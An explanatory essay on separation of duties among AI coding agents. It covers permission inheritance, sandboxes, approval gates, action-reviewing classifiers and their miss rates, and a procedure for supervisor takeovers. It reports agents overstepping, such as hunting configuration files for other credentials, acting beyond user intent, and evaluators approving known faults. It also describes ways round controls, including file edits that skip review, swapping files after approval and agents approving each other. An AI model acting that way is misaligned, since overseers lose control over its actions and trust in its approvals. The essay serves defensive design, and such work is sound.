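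Helper agents can also get around the restriction. OpenCode's planning agent can start helpers that have the shell, and even the helper meant for exploring code could bring about all 537 outcomes alone. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helpers inherit the main agent's permissions. Chen and colleagues call this authority replication, because each new agent can do the same things independently. In authority separation, the new agent has to take part for an outcome to happen. They measure separation by the average size of the smallest group that can bring about an outcome. In Codex's two approval modes, 318 outcomes need one party and 279 need two, so the average is (318 + 2 × 279) ÷ 597, or about 1.47. In Full Access mode, it is exactly 1. These figures describe what each mode permits, not how often agents use the permission.

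*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, recommends that an agent delegating part of a task pass on only the permissions that part requires, rather than letting the helper inherit all the agent's permissions. A reviewer of the payment fix could then start a helper to read the payment provider's documentation, but the helper couldn't edit the code on the reviewer's behalf.

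Reviewers often need to run the code, which they can't do without a shell. A sandbox lets them keep the shell but limits the files and networks that any command can reach. The shop could give its reviewer a disposable copy of the project, where it could run and even alter the payment fix without affecting the version awaiting release. The agents must not be able to change the sandbox settings. The configuration shown in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* has a separate requirements file that permits only two sandbox modes, one that can read files and one that can also write inside the working folder.

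Sandboxes also work better than software that inspects each command, because an agent can often write the same command in a form the software doesn't recognise. Jing ran 88 harmful commands with and without a sandbox. The sandbox stopped 45 that otherwise ran, and no command ran only with the sandbox on. The sandbox blocked deletions outside the working folder on the same disk volume, but allowed one on another volume.

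### Separate identities

If every agent has its own account and credentials, the log can show that the worker wrote the payment fix and the coordinator later changed it. This lets other rules refer to particular agents and makes a takeover visible, though it doesn't prevent one.

The log is misleading if an agent uses someone else's credentials. If the administrator's token had worked for OpenCode, the log might have attributed the action to the administrator. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case, adapted from the company's internal incident log. An agent failed to log in partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Agents therefore need separate accounts and must not be able to read each other's credentials.

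A log can also lose entries. Jing found that about 10% of records disappeared when two processes wrote to the same log at once, and about 31% when eight did. Making the processes take turns stopped the losses but made each write take about four and a half times as long. Agent teams often work in parallel, so this could easily happen in the shop. If the entry for the coordinator's edit disappears, a rule that depends on the log will let the coordinator approve its own code.

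Some systems also control who can hand out permissions. In *L3M* (2026), a design for running agents, an agent can grant permissions to the helpers it starts but never to itself. A coordinator without editing rights therefore can't take over the work by adding those rights to its own account.

Identities are harder to track when work passes through several agents. Suppose the coordinator hires an outside agent to fix the payment code, and that agent hands the testing to a third. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the outside agent should check the third agent's work and sign a report on it. The coordinator would then rely on that signature, ideally after an independent body has certified that the outside agent monitors its helpers properly. The tests could still be inadequate, because the signature only identifies who vouched for them.

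### A rule that follows the work

*ContextNest* (2026), a system for managing the documents that AI agents use, applies dynamic separation. In its governed mode, nobody can publish a version they wrote, even if they have reviewing rights. Every change of status must go through an interface that enforces this rule, so an altered or faulty app can't get around it.

The shop needs a broader rule than ContextNest's, which compares the approver with the author of one version. If the worker writes the payment fix and the coordinator then changes a line, the coordinator is the author of the new version, and the worker could approve code that is mostly its own. The record should therefore include everyone who has edited the change since the last release. It should also include any agent whose context contains the conversation in which an edit happened, since models judge work more leniently in the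 conversation that produced it.

The release system could apply the following rule, with its records stored where no agent can alter them:

```
when an agent edits the change:
    add the agent to the list of editors
    add its conversation to the list of conversations
    cancel any approval

when an agent approves the change:
    refuse if the agent has no approval rights
    refuse if the agent is on the list of editors
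    refuse if its context includes a listed conversation
    otherwise record the agent and a fingerprint of the code

when an agent asks for release:
    refuse if there is no approval
    refuse if the code no longer matches the fingerprint
    otherwise release the code, use up the approval
        and clear both lists
```

The fingerprint is a short code computed from the files, and it changes if anyone alters even one character. Receiving a message or a final report from the worker doesn't count as sharing the worker's conversation, because if it did, the coordinator could never approve anything.

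Suppose the coordinator and the reviewer both start with approval rights.

| Event | Editors on record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The worker writes the payment fix | Worker | The coordinator or the reviewer may approve it |
| A test fails and the coordinator changes the code | Worker, coordinator | The coordinator loses its right to approve this change |
| The coordinator tries to approve the code | Worker, coordinator | Refused |
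| The reviewer approves the code | Worker, coordinator | Approval recorded for this exact code |
| The reviewer extends the order memory from a minute to a day | Worker, coordinator, reviewer | Approval cancelled, and the reviewer loses its right to approve |
| A copy of the coordinator, with the same conversation, tries to approve | Worker, coordinator, reviewer | Refused |
| A second reviewer with a fresh context approves the code | Worker, coordinator, reviewer | Approval recorded |
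| The release system checks the fingerprint | None after release | Code released and approval used up |

Under this rule, the coordinator can still rescue a failing job. It then can't approve the result, but it can approve other changes, such as the new refund page.

Jing's experiments show why the last part of the pseudocode is necessary. The first version of Jing's gate checked the description of an approved action but not the file that would run. In two of seven tests, someone could swap the file after approval and delete a decoy file. Once the gate checked the file itself, none of the seven attacks worked. Approvals also had to expire after one use, because the gate had blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an old approval. *L3M* also ties each approval to exact bytes, and it doesn't let any party both write and run them.

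The rule fails if code can reach the live server another way, for example if the coordinator can copy files straight to it. Jing's benchmark gives an idea of how much can get through such side routes. With no controls, 98.3% of attempts to get around the rules succeeded. The full combination of planner, gate, executor and auditor cut this to 30.8%, and adding a sandbox cut it to 7.7%. Jing designed both the system and the attacks, and measured whether the system stopped forbidden actions, not whether the approved work was good.

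A coordinator could also write the exact code into an assignment and tell the worker to paste it in. Only the worker would then appear in the log as editor, and the coordinator could approve its own solution. To prevent this, the shop could accept approvals only from an agent that had no part in assigning the work.

Nash and Poland's lunchtime problem is smaller for agents, because the shop can start another reviewer in seconds. But if that reviewer runs on the same model as the editors, it still counts as a new party under the rule, even though it may make the same mistakes. Jing did not test collusion between agents, and quotes a warning from an industry analysis that agents can get around separation of duties by approving each other's requests.

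### Checks written before the work

A worker that writes its own tests may build any misunderstanding of the task into them. Someone else can prevent this by deciding what counts as success before the work starts.

*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriMAP, a system that separates checking from doing. A planner splits the job into subtasks and writes checks for each. Some checks are short Python programs that test, for example, whether a result has the right format or value. Others are written criteria that a separate model applies. A worker does the subtask, and its result must pass every check. If it fails three times, the planner writes a new plan, and the process can repeat up to five times.

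The results below compare VeriMAP with three alternatives: the planner's model doing the whole job alone, a team without checks, and a team whose verifier gets only the subtask's instructions. In every team, a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, did the work.

| Planner and type of problem | One agent | Team without checks | Team with general verifier | VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, hard programming | 36.5% | 28.4% | 28.4% | 40.5% |
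| GPT-4.1, olympiad mathematics | 40.8% | 21.4% | 29.0% | 41.2% |
| o3, olympiad mathematics | 58.6% | 47.8% | 56.9% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4.1, questions across several articles | 68.4% | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| o3, questions across several articles | 31.8% | 52.0% | 65.8% | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, questions across several articles | 84.4% | 74.2% | 79.0% | 64.6% |

VeriMAP did well on programming and mathematics, although with GPT-4.1 as planner its lead over a single agent on olympiad problems was only 0.4 points. Part of its success came from making new plans. When it couldn't, its olympiad score with GPT-4.1 fell to 32.0%, still above the general verifier's 23.6% under the same limit.

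On questions that required reading several articles, VeriMAP did worse than the general verifier with two of the three planners. With Claude Sonnet 4, it did worse with its checks than with none. This may be partly due to the type of check, since programming tasks had mostly Python checks, while the article questions had about seven written criteria each and almost no Python. An answer has to pass every check, so even a small error rate on each one can reject many good answers. If each of seven criteria wrongly rejected a good answer 5% of the time, independently of the others, about 30% of good answers would fail. Xu and colleagues suggest another reason, that writing a good plan may be harder than answering the question for a model that already answers it well. All these models are now old, so the exact scores matter less than the pattern.

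Nothing in VeriMAP checks the planner. The planner writes the assignment and the checks from the same reading of the request, so an omission can appear in both. In the payment fix, the coordinator's assignment left out deliberate repeat purchases. Its checks would probably have left them out too, and passed code that rejected genuine orders. VeriMAP also hides the original request from its workers to keep their jobs simple. The worker in the payment fix could notice the missing condition only because it had the manager's request.

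The checks can also change. When work keeps failing, the planner writes a new plan with new checks. This is useful if the old check was wrong, but it also lets the planner replace a check that was right. The shop could treat the checks as a separate piece of work and apply the dynamic rule to them. A second agent would compare them with the manager's request before the worker started, and any later change would need new approval.

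A precise check can still test the wrong thing. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark in which models translated ordinary descriptions into a formal planning language. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. The review rates most of its main findings at its lowest level of certainty. A Python test for double charges is also easier to write than a formal plan, but the shop's test could still run without errors and not check what the manager wanted.

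Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", in which an agent delegates a task only if someone can verify the result precisely. Otherwise the agent keeps splitting the task until each part has a suitable check, such as a proof or an automated test. For results that the delegating agent can't judge itself, they suggest a third party, such as an auditing agent or a human expert. They exempt short, predictable tasks of little importance, which an agent can do directly. They don't support the proposal with experiments, and parts that pass their own checks may still not work together. For example, the payment fix and the refund page could use conflicting formats for the order records.

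### Rules on messages

An agent that can't approve its own work might try to pass along an approval instead. It might write, "The manager has approved this release," and the next agent might believe it.

Claude Code has several defences against this. According to Anthropic, it tells the receiving agent that a message came from another Claude session and not from the user. A teammate can't answer a permission prompt on the user's behalf, and a teammate that has been refused an action may not ask another to do it. In auto mode, the classifier that reviews actions treats a relayed approval as untrusted input. The classifier also checks each message before delivery and can block it.

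The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision. It found that the classifier was worse at catching overreach when it also received those explanations and the results of the agent's actions. Removing the explanations is a stronger protection than telling a judge to ignore misleading notes, which helped only partly in Brown and colleagues' experiments.

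Delegation creates another problem because the coordinator's instruction looks to a helper agent like a request from the user, so everything in it appears to have the user's permission. The classifier therefore checks the instruction when the coordinator sends it, while it can still compare the instruction with the user's actual request. It checks the helper's actions again when the work comes back, but by then it can only attach a warning.

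### Automatic action reviewers

OpenAI has a similar reviewer for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains why the reviewer is a separate agent. The main agent's training rewards it for finishing the user's task, so it may treat a request for approval as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should go ahead.

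Both companies have published how often their reviewers miss actions they should block.

| Reviewer | Test | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Claude Code auto mode, after improvements | Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company | 7% |
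| Codex Auto-review | Artificial cases of going beyond what the user wanted | 9.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Artificial prompt injections (instructions planted in material the agent reads) | 0.7% |

These figures don't show which product is better because each company used its own tests. The 17% is probably the most informative, since it comes from Claude's mistakes in real sessions, but it amounts to only about nine actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it might count a request to "clean up" a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

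False alarms were rare. Auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, and Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests it received inside OpenAI. A badly configured reviewer can block many more legitimate actions. *Parallax* (2026) describes one that blocked none of 50 legitimate actions in its default setting but 18 in its strictest. Fourteen of those 18 blocks came from a classifier trained to recognise planted instructions in text, which wrongly flagged ordinary actions.

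Anthropic paid for an evaluation that compared products on 72 prompt-injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. It is hard to judge Anthropic's reviewer from these results, because the latest Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. But 19.03% of the attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded without Auto-review, so OpenAI's reviewer seems to have stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

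Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security. Testers found ways to mislead it, and a deceptive model could make a harmful request look harmless.

A bigger limitation for the payment fix is that neither reviewer would normally see the takeover. Auto mode lets an agent edit files inside the project without consulting the classifier, because people can review those edits later. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex also skips review for actions that stay within the sandbox. A coordinator could therefore rewrite the payment code under either system without triggering a check. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test on 128 ambiguous tasks in running and releasing software, where auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many of those actions got past the classifier as file edits.

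Gemini CLI has an optional reviewer with wider coverage. When Chen and colleagues switched it on in the most permissive mode, the average number of parties needed for an outcome rose from 1.01 to 1.99, and only 11 of 552 outcomes could be reached without review. They counted the reviewer as a separate party regardless of how carefully it checked the work, so the average measures the reviewer's coverage, not the quality of its reviews.

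They also found that Codex's reviewer could produce 134 of the 599 outcomes without the main agent, though they don't report that it has ever done so. OpenAI added the reviewer to keep approval separate from the work, but it can apparently do some of the work itself, so the shop would need to restrict the reviewer's tools, as with any other supervisor.

### Official guidance

NIST's control on separation of duties applies to organisations in general and doesn't specify how to divide work among agents. Jing points to a companion control, AU-9, which requires organisations to protect audit records, such as the log behind the dynamic rule, from unauthorised changes and deletion.

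The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, advises organisations to limit each agent's tools, manage agents' identities and access, and require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also recommends regular audits of whether human oversight still works, because people tend to trust automated systems too much. One of the standard designs it describes is a supervising agent that coordinates specialised ones. Its executive summary doesn't mention separating duties between agents, and relies on human checkpoints for the most serious decisions.

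According to Jing, OWASP's verification standard for AI systems requires ordinary software or a policy engine, not the model, to decide what an agent may do. This rules out relying on instructions alone to restrict the agent. The requirement doesn't specify which agents may approve which work, so a policy engine could meet it and still let the coordinator approve its own payment code.

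## What separation costs, and when a supervisor should step in

A critic of these designs could advise the shop to give the payment fix to one strong agent and let it finish. One agent costs less than several, never waits for a colleague, and has the whole job in its context, so no detail is lost in a handoff. If it hardly ever makes mistakes, a reviewer would have almost nothing to find.

Some evidence supports each of these arguments, but much of it concerns splitting a job among several agents. The shop could give the whole job to one agent and still have a second party check the result.

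### A game maker built by three agents

In March 2026, Anthropic published an engineer's account of getting Claude to build whole applications without human help. The engineer was Prithvi Rajasekaran, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development*. He had noticed that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was clearly mediocre, so he split the job among three agents.

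A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full product description. A generator wrote the code, one feature at a time. An evaluator then clicked through the running program's pages as a user would and checked what the program stored in the database. The evaluator scored the work on several criteria, and the work went back if any score was low.

Before writing each feature, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify that it worked. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed on what would count as done. The agreement for a game's level editor had 27 criteria. In the payment fix, a reviewer who had the manager's request could have used this step to ask about deliberate repeat purchases before any code was written. Anthropic describes no similar check on the planner, and VeriMAP has the same gap.

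At first, the evaluator was a poor check. It found real faults, then reasoned that they didn't matter and approved the work anyway. It also tended to miss subtle bugs because it tested only the obvious cases. Rajasekaran read its logs for verdicts he disagreed with and revised its instructions, repeating this several times before he found its grading reasonable. He still thought this was far easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

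Rajasekaran compared the full system with a single agent, both running on Claude Opus 4.5, by asking each to build a program for making simple video games. The full system cost over 20 times as much. The single agent's program looked fine at first, but the characters in its game appeared on the screen and did not respond to the controls. The full system's game was playable, although Rajasekaran got stuck behind a wall too high to jump.

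The game comparison can't show how much the evaluator contributed. One engineer judged a few runs of a system he had built. The planner had turned the request into 16 features, so the two programs were not attempts at the same job. He also didn't give the single agent a similar budget, and extra computation can improve results by itself. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026), a team of generic assistants scored 54.4% on a science test and a team with expert roles scored 53.4%, which suggests that the teams' benefit came from running the model more times. The evaluator's logs are better evidence because they record specific faults that the generator had left in the code.

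### When a check stops paying for itself

Rajasekaran simplified the system after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. The new generator no longer needed the work divided into stages, and the evaluator now checked the program only after the generator finished building. He found that the evaluator had become "unnecessary overhead" on tasks the generator handled reliably, but it still helped on harder ones. A music production program took about four hours and $124 to build, and the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. In the next round, it found that the record button didn't record anything.

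Anthropic gives no error rates for the easier or harder tasks, so the boundary between them is Rajasekaran's judgement. That judgement is plausible, because a strong model's review of its own work can bring no net improvement. In the coding trial, Claude Opus 4.7 fixed three of its own drafts and broke three others.

Anthropic's advice is to pay for an evaluator when a task is beyond what the model does reliably alone. But the decision should also depend on how much an error would cost. A check is worth having if:

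e × c × L > K + (1 − e) × f × R

Here e is the chance that the work is wrong, c is the chance that the reviewer catches an error, and L is the loss if an error gets through. K is the cost of the review, f is the chance that the reviewer rejects good work, and R is the cost of dealing with a wrong rejection.

Suppose 1% of the worker's changes are wrong, the reviewer catches 80% of errors, and each error that gets through costs the shop $1,000. The check then saves an average of $8 per change. If a review costs $3, and 5% of good changes lead to a false alarm that costs $20, the check costs about $4 per change. With a better model that is wrong only 0.1% of the time, the check would save 80 cents, which is less than it costs. But if an error in the payment code costs $10,000, checking a payment change still saves $8. The shop could reasonably stop reviewing changes to button labels and keep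 reviewing changes to payments, even though the same model writes both.

The shop also has to know the error rate. If it stops checking altogether, it won't find out when a new model or a new kind of task raises the rate. It could keep track with little effort by reviewing a random sample of the changes it would otherwise release unchecked.

### One agent against a team

The largest controlled comparison is Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models on six sets of tasks, with the same tools and prompts, and tried to give single agents and teams equal computing budgets. In one type of team, a coordinator assigned the work and cross-checked what the other agents produced. The average success rates on five of the six sets were:

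| Task | One agent | Team with a coordinator | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Repairing real software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

On the sixth, web research, the coordinated team and the single agent did about equally well.

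The team did best on financial analysis, where separate agents could study a company's filings, news and operations at the same time. It did worst on planning, where each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and finished in three turns. The team assigned one agent to find the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to make the wall. Across all the tasks, coordinated teams averaged 27.7 turns and single agents averaged 7.2, an overhead of 285%.

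Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in teams whose agents worked separately with no cross-checking, but only 4.4 in teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the records of each run. The number of failed tasks grew by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. Teams without cross-checking succeeded on 37.0% of tasks, coordinated teams on 46.3% and single agents on 46.6%. So the coordinator seems to have prevented most of the harm that came from adding agents, but the team still did no better overall than one agent.

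The software repairs are the closest match to the payment fix, and the difference there was small. Each model attempted only 20 of those tasks with each type of team, too few to show whether the coordinator slightly helped or hurt. The models are also old.

Kim and colleagues propose that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The statistical support for this threshold weakened when they accounted for all the results coming from just six sets of tasks. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, October 2026) tested the rule on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The agent team had a planner that talked to the customer, a second agent that looked up and changed records, and an adviser on company policy.

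The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed Yang and Shi's main technical checks, and about equally well in the other. In the two combinations where the 45% rule clearly predicted a benefit, the team's success rate was 13 and 22 percentage points lower than the single agent's. Most of the average loss came from conversations in which the team reached its limit on tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, though that limit was generous for a single agent. When Yang and Shi removed the limit for three combinations, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times the single agent's typical number of tokens.

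This is strong evidence against that design but weak evidence against separation of duties, because the adviser could not block anything and gave its opinion only when the planner asked. With one of the models, GPT-5 mini, the planner asked in at most 21 of 150 conversations for each company. The agent that changed the records had no formal veto either. So it isn't surprising that the team made about as many wrongful changes to records as the single agent (43 compared with 55, in 1,950 conversations each). Yang and Shi outlined a version in which the adviser could veto an order or a message, but did not test it.

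### What a handoff loses

Yang and Shi's team also shows how a handoff can go wrong. The planner could not see the definitions of the second agent's tools. Of its orders to change a record, 13% named a tool that didn't exist, and only a quarter were carried out exactly as written. In a small trial where the planner could see the definitions, 13 of 18 such orders were carried out exactly.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a mathematical reason to expect such losses. Let Y be the right answer, C everything in a single agent's context, and M a message written from C for another agent. Then:

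I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

The formula, in which I measures how much one thing reveals about another, means that a message can't reveal more about the answer than the material it came from. An ideal agent with the full context will therefore do at least as well as an ideal agent with only the message, because it could write the same message and work from that.

The experiments used questions that require several facts in sequence, and gave single agents and teams the same amount of reasoning. A single agent was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every token budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning. The lead was often small. With 500 tokens of reasoning, for example, single agents averaged 39.0% and teams that passed work along a chain averaged 37.6%.

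Tran and Kiela acknowledge that the argument is limited because real models don't use long contexts perfectly, so a short, well-chosen message can sometimes be more useful than the full record. The argument also doesn't apply to a reviewer that collects its own evidence. If the reviewer sends the payment software two identical requests and sees two charges, it has learned something that wasn't in the worker's context.

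Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reaches a similar conclusion from practice. It reports that teams of agents typically use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, and often take longer overall. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents used more tokens coordinating than doing the work. Anthropic therefore advises giving a feature and its tests to the same agent, which already has the context. It makes an exception for an agent that only verifies the result, because that agent can test a program without knowing how it was written.

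The verifier still needs the original request as well as the worker's tests, because the tests may reflect the worker's misunderstanding of the request. Anthropic also warns that verifiers often approve work after running one or two tests and seeing them pass, and recommends explicitly instructing them to run every test.

### One agent writes and another reviews

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, changed its position on this question. In June 2025, it published a post called *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, which timkellogg.me's *The Case Against Multi-Agents* (2025) discussed at the time. Walden Yan, one of the company's founders, explained the argument in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025). Suppose two agents build a copy of Flappy Bird, one making the background and the other the bird. The first might produce scenery that looks like a Mario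 game, while the second draws a bird that doesn't match it. Every piece of work involves small decisions about style and method, and agents working in parallel don't know about each other's.

Yan recommended a single agent, or agents that work one after another with the full history. He noted that some coding tools restrict their helper agents to reading files, which avoids most of these conflicts.

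Ten months later, Cognition wrote that a narrower kind of team works, in which "agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded", meaning that one agent makes all the changes and the others advise or review. According to ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), Cognition's review agent starts with a fresh context and finds an average of two bugs in each change that Devin submits, 58% of them severe. Cognition reports these figures about its own product, and ZenML's summary includes neither a false-alarm rate nor a comparison with review in the original session.

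This arrangement answers much of the argument about handoffs. The worker keeps its whole context and writes all the code, so nobody has to explain half the job to a second writer. But the code doesn't need the reviewer's approval. Devin, the writer, filters the reviewer's findings using what it knows of the user's instructions. This prevents pointless changes but also lets Devin dismiss a correct objection. In the shop, the payment worker could answer the reviewer's objections while the reviewer kept the final decision.

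Cognition has also returned to larger teams. Its *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) describes a coordinator that gives parts of a job to other copies of Devin and resolves conflicts between their results. Resolving a conflict can mean rewriting code from both sides, so the combined version needs a review even if each part has passed one.

### Small jobs, stalled workers and emergencies

*Why Delegate*, a lesson from the web hosting company Vercel, advises a coordinating agent to keep a task that it could finish in three steps, because starting a helper adds overhead. This is sensible advice about who should do the work, but a quick job can still be risky. For example, changing how long the payment software stores an order takes one line of code. The coordinator can write that line itself as long as somebody else approves it.

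When a worker stalls, the supervisor usually has better options than taking over, such as starting a replacement with a written note of the job's state and the next steps. Rajasekaran's team found this essential with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to lose track of long tasks and to finish too early as its context filled up. Starting a replacement takes time and tokens, and it works only if the note is complete.

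Another option is to let the worker consult a stronger model and continue the job itself. ZenML describes how Cognition tried this with a small, fast model that could consult a larger one. The small model was poor at choosing when to consult it and what to ask about. The arrangement worked better between two strong models, such as Claude and GPT. A supervisor that detects that the worker has stalled could avoid part of this problem by offering advice before the worker requests it.

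If a replacement also fails, the supervisor has a better reason to take over. But two failures may mean that the assignment, which the supervisor probably wrote, is wrong. Before starting on the code, the supervisor should have another agent compare the assignment with the original request.

Emergencies are the clearest case for stepping in, although they seldom require new code. Suppose the shop releases the payment fix and the new version rejects every order. The coordinator could restore the previous version, which had already passed a review. Some customers would again be charged twice, but the shop could take orders while the worker corrected the fix. The coordinator could also pause all payments. Both actions are quick and easy to reverse, so the shop could authorise them in advance and keep the stricter rules for new code.

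### Emergency access and compensating controls

Security teams often keep a "break-glass" account for emergencies, with powers that nobody needs for daily work. Using it sets off an alert, and the system records everything the user does. Access ends after a short time, and somebody else then reviews the record.

Accountants use compensating controls when an organisation can't separate duties in the normal way. A small charity with one bookkeeper can't have different people record and pay its bills. Instead, a trustee might receive the bank statements directly and compare them with the accounts every month. The bookkeeper could still make a false payment but would find it hard to hide for long.

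Controls of this kind often find a problem only after it has happened, whereas separation of duties is meant to prevent it. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), which sets the rules for American federal agencies, emphasises prevention. Prevention is especially important with agents, because a faulty payment program could charge thousands of customers before the next monthly check. The shop has much less excuse than the charity for letting one party do everything, because it can easily start extra reviewers.

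### A procedure for takeovers

The shop could combine these practices into a procedure, enforced by the release system where possible:

1. **Declare the takeover.** The coordinator names the job, the reason and the evidence, such as the worker's error message. The system records this, alerts the manager and stops the worker, so that two agents don't edit the same files.
2. **Limit its time and scope.** The system lets the coordinator edit the payment files, and nothing else, for 30 minutes. The permission then expires automatically, and the coordinator has to make a new request if it needs longer.
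3. **Pass the watching role to another party.** A second agent receives the manager's request, the current assignments and any unanswered messages. It deals with the refund worker and can stop the coordinator's repair if the two jobs conflict.
4. **Have someone else review the result.** Under the dynamic approval rule, the coordinator has already lost its right to approve this change. A reviewer that neither wrote the code nor assigned the work compares it with the manager's request and runs its own tests.

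If new code can't wait for a review, the system could release it, then restore the previous version unless a reviewer approves the new code within, say, an hour. This deadline makes the later review hard to forget.

The fourth step has the most support from research on AI systems, mainly from Khullar and colleagues' ratings and Rajasekaran's evaluator, though Song's results are less encouraging. None of these experiments involved a supervisor finishing another agent's work. Work completed this way may be harder to review because two agents with different plans wrote parts of it.

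For the second step, Jing's tests show that software can make a permission expire after one use, but not whether a time limit improves the work. A short limit might encourage a hurried repair. The third step relies on experience with hospital teams, incident commanders and Flight 401, and its value for agents is the least certain.

The first step is also based on human practice, and it may not transfer well to agents. An employee who uses emergency access without good reason risks embarrassment or dismissal, but an agent has no such deterrent. It may also be misled by a false report of an emergency planted in a message. For the most powerful permissions, the shop should therefore require either the manager's agreement or a signal that the coordinator doesn't control, such as a sudden rise in failed payments.

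The shop should also count its takeovers. If the manager gets alerts every hour, approving them will become a habit, as it did for the testers who saw many permission prompts. Frequent takeovers of the same kind of job would suggest that the shop has divided the work badly. It could then permanently assign that job to the coordinator and have another agent check it.
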